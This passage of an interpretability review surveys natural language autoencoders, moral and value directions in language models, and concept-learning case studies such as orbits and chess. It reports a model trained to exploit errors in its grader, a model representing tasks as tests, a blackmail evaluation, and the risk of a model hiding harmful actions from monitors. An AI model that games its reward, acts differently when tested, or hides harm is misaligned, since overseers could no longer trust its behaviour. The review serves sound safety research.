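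The last test mixed math solutions with political value judgments. A good method should be confident about the math and give the value judgments scores in the middle. If a method's scores varied equally on both, the math would account for 50% of the total variation. The math accounted for less than 60% with every unsupervised method, even though some judged the math well. Such a probe might therefore give a confident answer on whether euthanasia harms the patient.

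Someone who uses these methods because no correct answers are available would also have no way to notice such failures. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss.

### Turning representations into sentences

All of these methods look for a single distinction chosen in advance. A natural language autoencoder instead describes whatever a representation contains, in ordinary English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the method in May. It gives fuller descriptions than the Jacobian lens, which reads out single words.

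It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes a representation h and writes a description z of a few paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce h again. Training rewards both for making

$$\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

small, where AR is the reconstructor. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers begin by training both copies on summaries of ordinary texts. According to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who give the details in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the reconstructions end up accounting for 60–80% of the variation in the representations.

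Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. This hidden motive caused odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor had to work out the motive, and it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for inspecting the model. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them.

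Anthropic also used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test. These signs appeared in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

### How researchers check the descriptions

Nobody can look up what a representation means, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions indirectly. In one test, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its representation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's representation. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had therefore captured part of what affects the model's writing.

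Making a prompt more realistic tended to reduce the signs of testing in the descriptions, and steering the model toward its representation of being tested increased them. However, on a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the descriptions showed fewer of these signs than the model's own written reasoning did, so the method can miss a concept that is clearly present.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. One mentioned a "white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the text. Claims are more often true when they are about general themes rather than details, or when they recur at several places in a text. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and looks for independent evidence before fully trusting them.

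Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the representation, but the description could still be wrong. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "harm" wherever the model represents illegality. The reconstructor would learn to turn "harm" back into illegality, so reconstruction would succeed despite the error, just as a consistent swap passes a test of cycle consistency. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstructions, which makes a private code unlikely. But these tests wouldn't expose the wrong label, because a paraphrase such as "injury" would carry the same mistaken meaning. The initial training on ordinary summaries is a better safeguard because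 it ties words to their usual meanings.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures how well one published autoencoder distinguishes true from false descriptions. The autoencoder's reconstructor ranked the description of the right representation above descriptions of other representations in all 320 comparisons. When the competing description was instead a copy of the right one with a single claim changed to something absent from the conversation, the reconstructor ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hardly distinguishable from chance. The original descriptions may themselves have contained false claims, which would make the test somewhat unfair. Still, a description that correctly identifies a conversation as one between a seller and a customer might be no guide to whether the seller lied.

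Changes to training can limit false claims in the descriptions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reward a description for narrowing down the range of representations it could fit, instead of for predicting one of them. This slowed the growth of false claims during training and kept the descriptions as useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a short final phase in which another model rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

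Bazzani and Mossing also tested for latent knowledge directly. They gave texts to the language model Qwen3-8B and asked when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what a student's native language was. The model was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own representations than when given the text itself. Longer training did not always improve the descriptions. After the early stages, information about a book's period became harder to recover even as the reconstructions kept improving, presumably because other details were more useful for reconstruction.

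The descriptions were less successful at explaining why the model gave a wrong answer. The researchers marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked whether the mark had caused the model's mistake, which they could check by removing it. Neither longer training nor their other improvements made the descriptions better at this. This is a serious gap for honesty, because a model that repeats a user's false claim may be flattering the user or may simply be wrong, and its output can be the same in both cases.

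## Studies of moral and other value concepts in language models

Searches without labels tend to find whichever feature is most prominent, so researchers looking for moral concepts have nearly always supplied labels. Their results indicate what a label-free method would have to find, and how reliable the findings are even when labels are used.

### Wrong actions with bad grammar scores

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral goodness from grammatical goodness, as people easily do. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. One group of people rated the morality of the actions and another rated the grammar, both from −10 to +10. A grammatically correct sentence about selling counterfeit cancer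 medication averaged −8.1 for morality and +8.2 for grammar. A badly garbled version of the kidney sentence averaged +8.7 for morality and −7.0 for grammar. Across all 68 sentences, the two ratings correlated at only 0.05.

The researchers then asked more than 30 models for the same ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. The model gave a grammar rating of −3.8 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave +9.3 to a sentence about spending retirement money on clean water, even though that sentence contains a small mistake as the paper quotes it.

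Only the grammar ratings were distorted. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and hardly at all with grammar. A second set of sentences gave a similar result for ratings of monetary value. These sentences were all grammatical, and each mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, whose worth the models had to rate. The table shows how strongly each model's ratings correlated with the right quantity and with morality.

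| Model | Grammar ratings: with grammar | Grammar ratings: with morality | Price ratings: with price | Price ratings: with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
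| Kimi K2.5 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Several models, including the last two in the table, distinguished all three kinds of value. Others distinguished morality from grammar but not from price. Cho and colleagues report that closed models don't show the grammar effect, which is true of the recent ones but not of GPT-3.5. The number of parameters made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.03), and models from the same family tended to behave similarly, so the cause may be how each developer trains its models.

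The researchers tested whether the model gives low ratings to both immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences simply because both are rare in text. They used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity had little relation to the moral ratings. When the researchers chose sentences with the same perplexity at every level of grammar, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40.

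### Directions that pass the usual checks

Cho and colleagues computed a moral direction as the difference between the models' average internal representations of 48 virtuous and 48 harmful actions. They did the same for grammar, with correct and incorrect sentences, and for price, with expensive and cheap things.

The directions then all passed the usual checks for accuracy (measuring the intended concept) and selectivity (measuring nothing else). Positions along the moral direction agreed with people's ratings of 464 new scenarios. The grammar direction separated new correct sentences from incorrect ones, and the price direction ranked new objects well in Qwen2.5 7B, with a correlation of 0.77. None of the directions correlated significantly with the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather.

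Yet in Qwen2.5 7B, the 68 test sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions were correlated. The correlation was highest, at 0.75, in layer 21. In that layer, a sentence's position along the "grammar" direction depended more on morality than on grammar, and the reported statistics imply that morality accounted for about three times as much of the variation. Positions along the moral direction did not depend significantly on grammar.

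A simple calculation shows how a direction can pass every check and still go wrong like this. Suppose that a sentence's morality a moves its representation along one direction and its grammar b moves it along another, and that the two directions have a cosine of 0.3. The measured positions are then

$$p_{\text{grammar}}=b+0.3\,a,\qquad p_{\text{moral}}=a+0.3\,b.$$

Suppose also that morality (a) and grammar (b) vary independently, but morality varies three times as widely. Morality then accounts for 45% of the variation in the grammar measurement, while grammar accounts for only 1% of the variation in the moral one. The two measurements correlate at 0.74. A test with sentences such as "I go to the store" and "I goes to the store" would not reveal morality's effect on the grammar measurement, because a stays the same and the grammar direction works perfectly. A test with animal sizes would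 not reveal it either, because they have no connection with a or b.

The checks did not reveal the problem because none of them varied morality and grammar independently. Researchers can design a test that does only if they already suspect that particular confusion. They might think to test whether a direction for consent also responds to harm, but they could easily miss a confusion as odd as the one between kindness and grammar. Concepts that move a model's representations only slightly are most at risk of being confused with others. A search for a broad moral direction might work fairly well, but a direction for consent could also pick up a lot of general approval or disapproval.

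Choosing a different layer doesn't reliably help. In Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and price directions had a correlation of 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle layer.

Cho and colleagues also intervened on the moral direction while the models gave their ratings. If d is the moral direction scaled to length 1, they replaced each representation x with

$$x'=x-2\,(d^\top x)\,d.$$

This flips the moral component, after an earlier attempt to delete it gave no reliable results. Flipping it in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B made the moral ratings worse, as expected, but brought the grammar ratings closer to people's. At the best layer, the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgments, but how it interferes is less clear. In the calculation above, deleting the moral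 component would remove the leak, while flipping it would only reverse the leak's sign, so the real mechanism must be more complicated.

Versions of the models from before instruction training showed the same internal overlap. Cho and colleagues suspect that ordinary language causes the overlap, because people use "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains.

### One moral direction or several

Some psychologists argue that all moral judgments are based on perceived harm. Moral Foundations Theory instead proposes several partly separate concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five concerns in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

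They computed a direction for each foundation from about 200 short scenarios and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In all seven models without instruction training, all five directions separated the relevant posts from others, so the models had learned the distinctions from text alone. But the weakest directions separated the posts only slightly, with an AUROC a little above 0.55 even at the best layer. Instruction training changed the directions differently depending on the developer. It sharpened the care direction in one Llama model but weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5 7B.

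Steering worked more consistently. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation almost linearly on a standard questionnaire. Steering also changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about other values and a question about political ideology. It reproduced a pattern found in people, in which loyalty, authority and sanctity are associated with conservatism. These results suggest that the directions capture more than the wording of one questionnaire, though they might mean only that the models have learned which opinions tend to occur together in people.

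Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for the theory that morality has several foundations. That inference seems weak, because they computed one direction per foundation from examples already sorted by foundation. Any categories that differ in subject matter would probably show some separation.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared such directions with one another. The study trained probes for six foundations (liberty was the sixth) on three small models from one developer. In the main model, the directions had an average cosine of 0.26, so they were distinct but had something in common. Directions found in the same way for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, had an average cosine of only 0.013. The moral directions' common element could still be emotional intensity, since moral sentences tend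 to be emotional and the study did not test for this.

The results depended heavily on the choice of contrasting examples. Each probe normally compared a sentence with a closely matched neutral one. When all six non-moral concepts instead shared one set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. Researchers who compare moral examples with general neutral text could therefore mistake a difference between loaded and bland writing for a moral concept.

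### Categories that appear only with labels

Reblitz-Richardson also used two standard clustering methods, which need no labels, to group a model's representations of moral sentences, and compared the groups with the six foundations. Even at the best layer, agreement was only 0.032 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Probes trained with labels, however, could tell moral sentences of every foundation from their neutral counterparts almost perfectly.

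This is discouraging for methods such as GeoWarP, which begin by clustering. Clustering would probably group moral sentences by something other than moral distinctions, such as topic, and leave those distinctions to the finer matching that follows. Matching two models might still work, since their clusters could correspond whatever they contain.

Even with labels, different examples led to different directions. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the six directions from 30 scenarios that other researchers had written and validated. The old and new directions for the same foundation were nearly at right angles, with cosines between 0.07 (authority) and 0.21 (liberty). Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so there was some agreement. Five scenarios per foundation are too few for a precise estimate, but the result resembles what Xing and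 colleagues found for emotions, where the choice of examples mattered more than the choice of model.

Directions learned from simple cases are also a poor guide to how a model represents hard ones. The study used dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, and found a direction for each kind of dilemma. Only about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of the simple directions for its two foundations, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Some of the rest probably reflects the dilemmas' more narrative style. The simple directions still ranked a dilemma above its neutral counterpart more than 90% of the time, but the cutoffs learned from simple sentences no longer worked, and those for authority and loyalty did little better than chance.

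### A moral probe in another model

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested whether moral probes trained on one model work in another. The probes estimated how much each step of a model's reasoning drew on each of five ethical theories, rather than distinguishing good from bad. The theories included utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and Kantian ethics, which judges them by duties. Another language model supplied the labels by dividing 100 points among the theories.

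Within a single model, the best layer was layer 63 of 81 for Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 for Qwen2.5-72B. For the transfer, the researchers tried every layer and reported the best one. The errors in the table are KL divergences between predicted and labeled mixtures.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Best layer | Error | Error of the target's own probe | Error of always guessing the usual mixture |
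|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Qwen | 5 | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.165 |
| Qwen | Llama | 41 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.159 |

The transferred probes had 32.5% and 47.6% more error than the target models' own probes, and even did worse than a guess that ignores the text. Huang and colleagues conclude that the representations are mostly specific to each model.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the researchers describe no map between the two models' coordinates. Without one, a probe should fail even if the models have identical geometry. Emotion directions likewise failed in another model until Xing and colleagues rotated them. The transfer of moral probes should be repeated with a rotation fitted to ordinary text, using the table as a baseline.

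### Values a model has, and values it is told to express

Researchers often find a direction by instructing a model to behave in a certain way and comparing the result with its normal behavior. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether this method finds the same direction as observing the model without instructions. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values, which include benevolence, security and power.

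The researchers gave models about 26,000 real user questions, once with no special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritize a certain value. Another model judged which answers expressed the value. The researchers then used the answers that did and didn't express it to compute an intrinsic direction and a prompted direction for each value.

The two directions partly overlapped. To find out how much of the steering effect depended on the overlap, Han and colleagues removed the shared part from each direction and steered Qwen2.5 7B with what remained. The table shows the average rise in the model's score for the intended value across five languages.

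| Steering direction | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Without the part the directions share, the prompted direction kept most of its effect on the questionnaire, but each direction lost about half its effect in free answers. The shared part seems to carry the meaning of the values. In a plot of the shared parts for all ten values, related values lay near each other and opposed ones lay apart, roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. The parts that differed had no such arrangement.

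The part unique to the prompted directions had less to do with values. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions was similar across the ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering along this difference also made models follow unrelated instructions more closely, such as which gender to use in a translation. For achievement, neurons specific to the intrinsic direction responded to personal projects and setbacks even where nobody mentioned achievement, while neurons specific to the prompted direction more often responded to keywords.

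An "honesty" direction found by telling a model to be honest may therefore partly represent obedience. A monitor based on it could indicate honesty when the model is following orders and miss dishonesty when no one has mentioned honesty.

### Representing what people call good and being guided by it

A model that predicts human writing benefits from representing what people call good, because it has to continue sermons and court judgments and write villains whom readers will recognize as villains. Its own choices could still depend on something else, just as a swindler needs to understand what customers regard as honest in order to deceive them.

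Probes can only establish that the representation exists. Steering shows that a direction can affect a model's output, but most of the steering in these studies changed questionnaire answers, which reflect what models say about values. Han and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct by using MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of unethical behavior in text-based games. Steering toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering toward benevolence reduced both. This result does not establish that the same direction determines what the model does without steering.

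To test whether a model uses a moral representation it already has, one can interfere with that representation and see whether the model's decisions change. Cho and colleagues did this and found that moral information influenced judgments about grammar and prices, where it should play no part. Their result is the clearest evidence here that models use a moral representation.

A better test of whether a value direction guides behavior would give a model a task in which deceiving a customer earns a higher score. If the model normally refrains but deceives once researchers delete its honesty direction, that direction helped prevent the deception. The researchers would also need to delete random directions for comparison, because general damage to the model can change its behavior too. Reblitz-Richardson deleted foundation directions without this comparison and so calls the results preliminary.

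It also matters how a model uses a representation. A model might predict whether people would call an action harmful, and use that prediction either to avoid the action or to hide it from them. In both cases the model would contain an accurate harm direction, and deleting that direction would change the model's behavior.

### What to look for when people disagree

These studies mostly avoid contested cases. Cho and colleagues used actions that nearly everyone would judge the same way and averaged the ratings of 41 people per sentence. Yu and colleagues kept only the Reddit posts that were confidently labeled with a single moral foundation. Huang and colleagues took their scenarios from existing benchmarks and acknowledge that some don't fit a single label. Agreement with human ratings on such material is reassuring, but it does not establish where a contested case such as euthanasia should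 fall along a harm direction.

When people disagree about a moral judgment, averaging their ratings can produce a view that none of them holds. If 60% of people rate an act of euthanasia at −8 and 40% rate it at +6, the average is −2.4, and a direction fitted to that average would score the act as a minor wrong. Taking the majority's answer gives a view that some people hold, but it treats a disputed judgment as a fact about the concept, and the answer can change depending on who is asked.

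It seems better to look for each group's concept separately. A model trained on everyone's writing probably represents several versions of harm, just as Farquhar and colleagues argue that it represents the beliefs of many groups. If Beckers and colleagues are right that disputes about euthanasia are often about the default outcome, these versions may share most of their structure and differ in one identifiable respect. Researchers could test this by computing a direction from each of two groups' labels and checking whether the directions classify only the disputed cases differently. Both groups would have to label the same examples, because a difference in examples alone can produce nearly perpendicular directions.

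Which version of the concept to use then depends on the purpose. A monitor that alerts a person could reasonably flag whatever any large group regards as harm, because a false alarm takes up only some of that person's attention. A strict prohibition based on the same broad concept might stop a doctor from doing something that the patient, the family and the law all accept, so it would need a narrower concept or a procedure for deciding whose concept applies. People who think there is a fact about whether euthanasia is harmful will object that all of these versions could be wrong. For them, the problem is the same as separating what is true from what people believe.

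Researchers disagree about which concepts make up morality. These studies divide it into five foundations, six foundations, five ethical theories or ten values, and each found directions for its own list. Finding directions for one list is therefore little evidence that a model divides morality in the same way.

A search without labels would not avoid these choices, since it may find whichever version of harm is most common in the training text. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that training mainly on English text biases models toward the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies.

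## Case studies of models whose concepts may not match ours

A language model biased toward the values of wealthy Western societies has still learned values that some people hold, because people wrote its training text. Most of the models in the earlier experiments had a similar advantage because they learned from human writing, captions or category labels. A method for any trained model would also have to work on networks trained on star charts, board games or simulated fluids, where the data doesn't come with human concepts. Researchers have studied a few such networks closely.

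### A planet predictor and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and on the distance r between them:

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

Kepler's geometry can predict a planet's position, but Newton's law also covers tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

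Their test assumes that a model's concepts show in how it generalizes from a little new data. If the network represents masses, distances and velocities, it should learn a simple function of them from only a few examples. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on 100 small datasets of such examples. The resulting networks often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

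They then gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on our own solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next, they fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and ran an automatic search for a short formula that described its force predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. For a simple method given the true masses, distances and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

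Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas may not support that conclusion. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one set of test systems, so the formulas may differ only because no short formula describes the network's errors.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original network represented force and that fine-tuning destroyed this representation. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its representations. In solar systems unlike those used for training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network.

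Vafa and colleagues had already explained that they did not rely on probes because many quantities may be readable from a network, and a probe doesn't show which of them the network uses. A probe could also easily read force from a network that doesn't represent gravity. Three successive positions close together in time are enough to calculate a planet's acceleration, and force is mass times acceleration. A network that accurately represents the last two positions and the next one therefore contains most of what a probe for force needs.

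In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more specific explanation. They first identified a flaw in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random starting vector, so neighboring bins began with unrelated vectors. Even after training, a linear probe could recover only 86% of the variation in the coordinates. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances.

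They then trained new transformers on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear probe could recover.

| Quantity | Network using 100 past positions | Network using 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 90% | 99.9% |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | 99.8% | about 90% |

The network with the longer context had learned Kepler's concepts instead of Newton's, and it predicted orbits more accurately. Kepler's concepts were a good substitute for the Newtonian ones that had seemed to be missing. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several world models can do equally well on a single task, and that more varied tasks would favor Newton's, because Kepler's ellipses don't describe chaotic motion.

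The 90% for force looks like a success on its own, and only the comparison with the ellipse suggests that the network relies on something else. A search for a value-relevant concept could go wrong in the same way. For example, a model that predicts hospital bills might represent how long patients stay and how much care they need. A probe for harm could do well on that model because harmed patients tend to stay longer, even if the model did not distinguish patients whom the treatment injured from those who arrived very ill.

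Vafa and colleagues also found that networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello tended to lose distinctions that don't affect which moves are allowed next. When they fine-tuned these networks to reproduce the board, the result was often wrong but still allowed the same next moves as the real board. In all five types of network they tested, boards that allow the same next moves were harder to tell apart than boards that don't. "Harmful" and "what people would call harmful" rarely lead to different next words, so a language model could blur them for the same reason.

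### Chess concepts that grandmasters did not have

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for concepts that people lack and tried to teach those concepts to four of the world's best players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

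The search needed no concept labels. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the choice, and looked for a direction v along which the positions in the chosen continuation score higher than those in a rejected one:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every step } t.$$

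Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are AlphaZero's representations of the chosen and rejected continuations after t moves. Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favors a direction with few nonzero entries. To find difficult positions, the researchers used only those where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training preferred different moves.

This produced many candidates, and two filters removed most of them. The first kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which excluded 97.6%. The second kept a concept only if directions typical of AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than directions typical of human games, which excluded 27.1% of the remainder.

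Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
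| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The four grandmasters together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but the study had no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's general style. The researchers did run a comparison for the student network, which learned a concept faster from examples of that concept than from random positions. A similar check for the grandmasters would have been to show some of them solutions for an unrelated concept.

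In one puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to advance the pawn in front of its own king, a plan that the grandmaster called "not natural". But Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero mostly gives familiar considerations unfamiliar weights, with less weight on captured pieces and more on space and active pieces. Even so, one player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while a pawn down, then missed AlphaZero's move in a related puzzle after the lesson.

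The result is encouraging because it suggests people can learn a model's concept from a few examples, even if nobody has a name for it. This is unusually easy to check in chess, where one can play on from a position and see who wins. But if a model's concept of harm differed from ours on a new case, we would have no final score to show which was better.

### A concept in pieces

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that a network can give all the right answers without any unified concept behind them. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A concept is fractured if a network handles it with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if changing it also changes unrelated things. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that control hair color might also alter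 the trees in the background.

Kumar and colleagues draw their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which variants would be parents of the next generation. Each picture is drawn by a small network that computes the color of every point from its coordinates. One line of breeding led to a skull. The team trained a second network, with the same layout but new random weights, to draw the same skull using the usual method of adjusting the weights step by step to reduce errors. The two pictures look identical.

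Since these networks take only positions as input, each neuron's activity can also be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the inner layers are a patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while doing so in the trained network just distorted the picture.

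A rotation can make an orderly representation look messy when its neurons are examined one at a time, so the trained network may only appear disordered because it holds the same concept in different coordinates. Kumar and colleagues tested this by examining combinations of neurons and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred network still changed in meaningful ways.

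This comparison is good evidence that identical outputs don't guarantee similar concepts, but much weaker evidence about large models. The trained network had to reproduce only one picture, so its training did little to encourage reuse, while people had selected the bred network's ancestors over many generations for producing interesting variants.

Kumar and colleagues give a language-model example from GPT-3 (2020). It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three attempts it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but they reply that correct answers wouldn't prove that the fracture has gone, because the trained network also draws a perfect skull. That is true, but it means only tests inside a model can settle the question. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues, in causal terms,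 that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still respond differently to interventions.

If a model's concept of harm were fractured, the model might use one mechanism for injuries and another for fraud. A probe trained on injuries would miss fraud, and a method looking for a single matching direction would find at most one of the two. Xing and colleagues found that emotion directions derived from stories were far from those derived from pictures. This could be a mild sign of fracture, although both had similar steering effects.

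### What further training does to a concept

Developers often continue to train a model after someone has studied it, and the orbit experiment is an extreme example of how this can change the model's representations. Internò and colleagues used CKA to compare the network's representations before and after fine-tuning. Similarity stayed close to 1 in the early layers but fell below 0.2 in the deeper layers, where force had been easiest to read, even though the weights there had changed by only about 10%.

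Part of the damage came from the fine-tuning examples, which were all from our own solar system, so the mass of the star never varied. Speed and distance became harder to read from the neurons that changed most, while mass was unaffected. Although the network was trained to predict true forces, it became worse at representing what determines force in other systems. Training only the last layer did less harm, with a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and true force in new systems.

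These figures describe how the geometry changed and don't measure how well an old probe works on the new network. Still, with a CKA below 0.2, there is little reason to expect the old probe to work. The evidence for language models is less direct. Yu and colleagues found that instruction training can sharpen or weaken moral directions, but their results don't show whether a direction found before the training would still be valid after it.

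Researchers could test this directly with little compute. They could find a direction for harm in a language model, fine-tune the model on something unrelated, such as programming, and measure the original direction's accuracy every thousand steps. They could also fit a new direction each time. If the new direction stayed accurate while the original failed, the concept would only have moved, and a few labeled examples would be enough to find it again. If both failed, the training would have damaged the concept or spread it out so that no single direction captured it.

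### Values about things in our own picture of the world

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people's values are mostly not about what they observe. A parent wants a child to be happy, and would not be satisfied if the child only seemed happy. But the parent has to infer whether the child is happy, so happiness is a variable in the parent's own model of the world. To give a machine this goal, we have to say which variable in the machine's model corresponds to the parent's, and there may be none.

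A physician of the 1600s might have wanted above all to keep a patient's four humors in balance. Modern medicine has no humors, so no search of a modern medical model would find them, however good the method. We can still guess what the physician would want, because balancing the humors was meant to make people well. But that guess relies on our understanding of the physician's purposes, and someone who valued the balance for its own sake would not accept it.

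Some present-day concepts could turn out to be like the humors. Many people think consent counts only if the person could truly have chosen otherwise. If no accurate model of the brain contains anything that fits this description, a machine would have to use a substitute, such as the absence of threats and deception. People would then disagree about whether the substitute preserves what they care about.

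One reply is that a capable system can always predict what people would say. Even a machine that represented the world only as particles could work out how a person would answer "Did she consent?" This gives the machine a usable stand-in for the concept, but the stand-in is the human simulator from the vault example. It is right only where people would be right, and it becomes less well defined in situations that no person will ever see or could understand.

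### When a system searches for the highest score

An imperfect match can describe ordinary cases well enough and still fail badly as a goal. Suppose a hospital system can choose among a million treatment plans and scores each one with a measure of well-being read from its representations. For 999,990 plans, the true value is between 0 and 10, and the score is never off by more than 1. The other ten plans keep patients permanently sedated. The measure scores them 50 because sedated patients show no distress, but their true value is −100. If the system picks the plan with the highest score, it will choose one of these ten.

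| How the system uses the measure | Chance of choosing a sedation plan |
|---|---|
| Picks a plan at random, ignoring the score | 1 in 100,000 |
| Picks at random from the 10,000 highest scores | 1 in 1,000 |
| Picks the highest score | certain |

Testing would probably not reveal the problem. If researchers checked 1,000 random plans by hand, there would be a 99% chance that none of the ten was among them, and the measure would seem accurate to within a point, as it is on almost every plan. The search fails because it selects for high scores, and the largest errors produce the highest scores.

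If the score were never off by more than 1 point for any plan, the highest-scoring plan would be at most 2 points worse than the best one. How badly a search can go wrong therefore depends on the largest error among the options it can reach, while a test on ordinary cases measures the typical error. A more powerful system makes the problem worse because it can reach more options. The machine that manufactures smiling figures fails in the same way.

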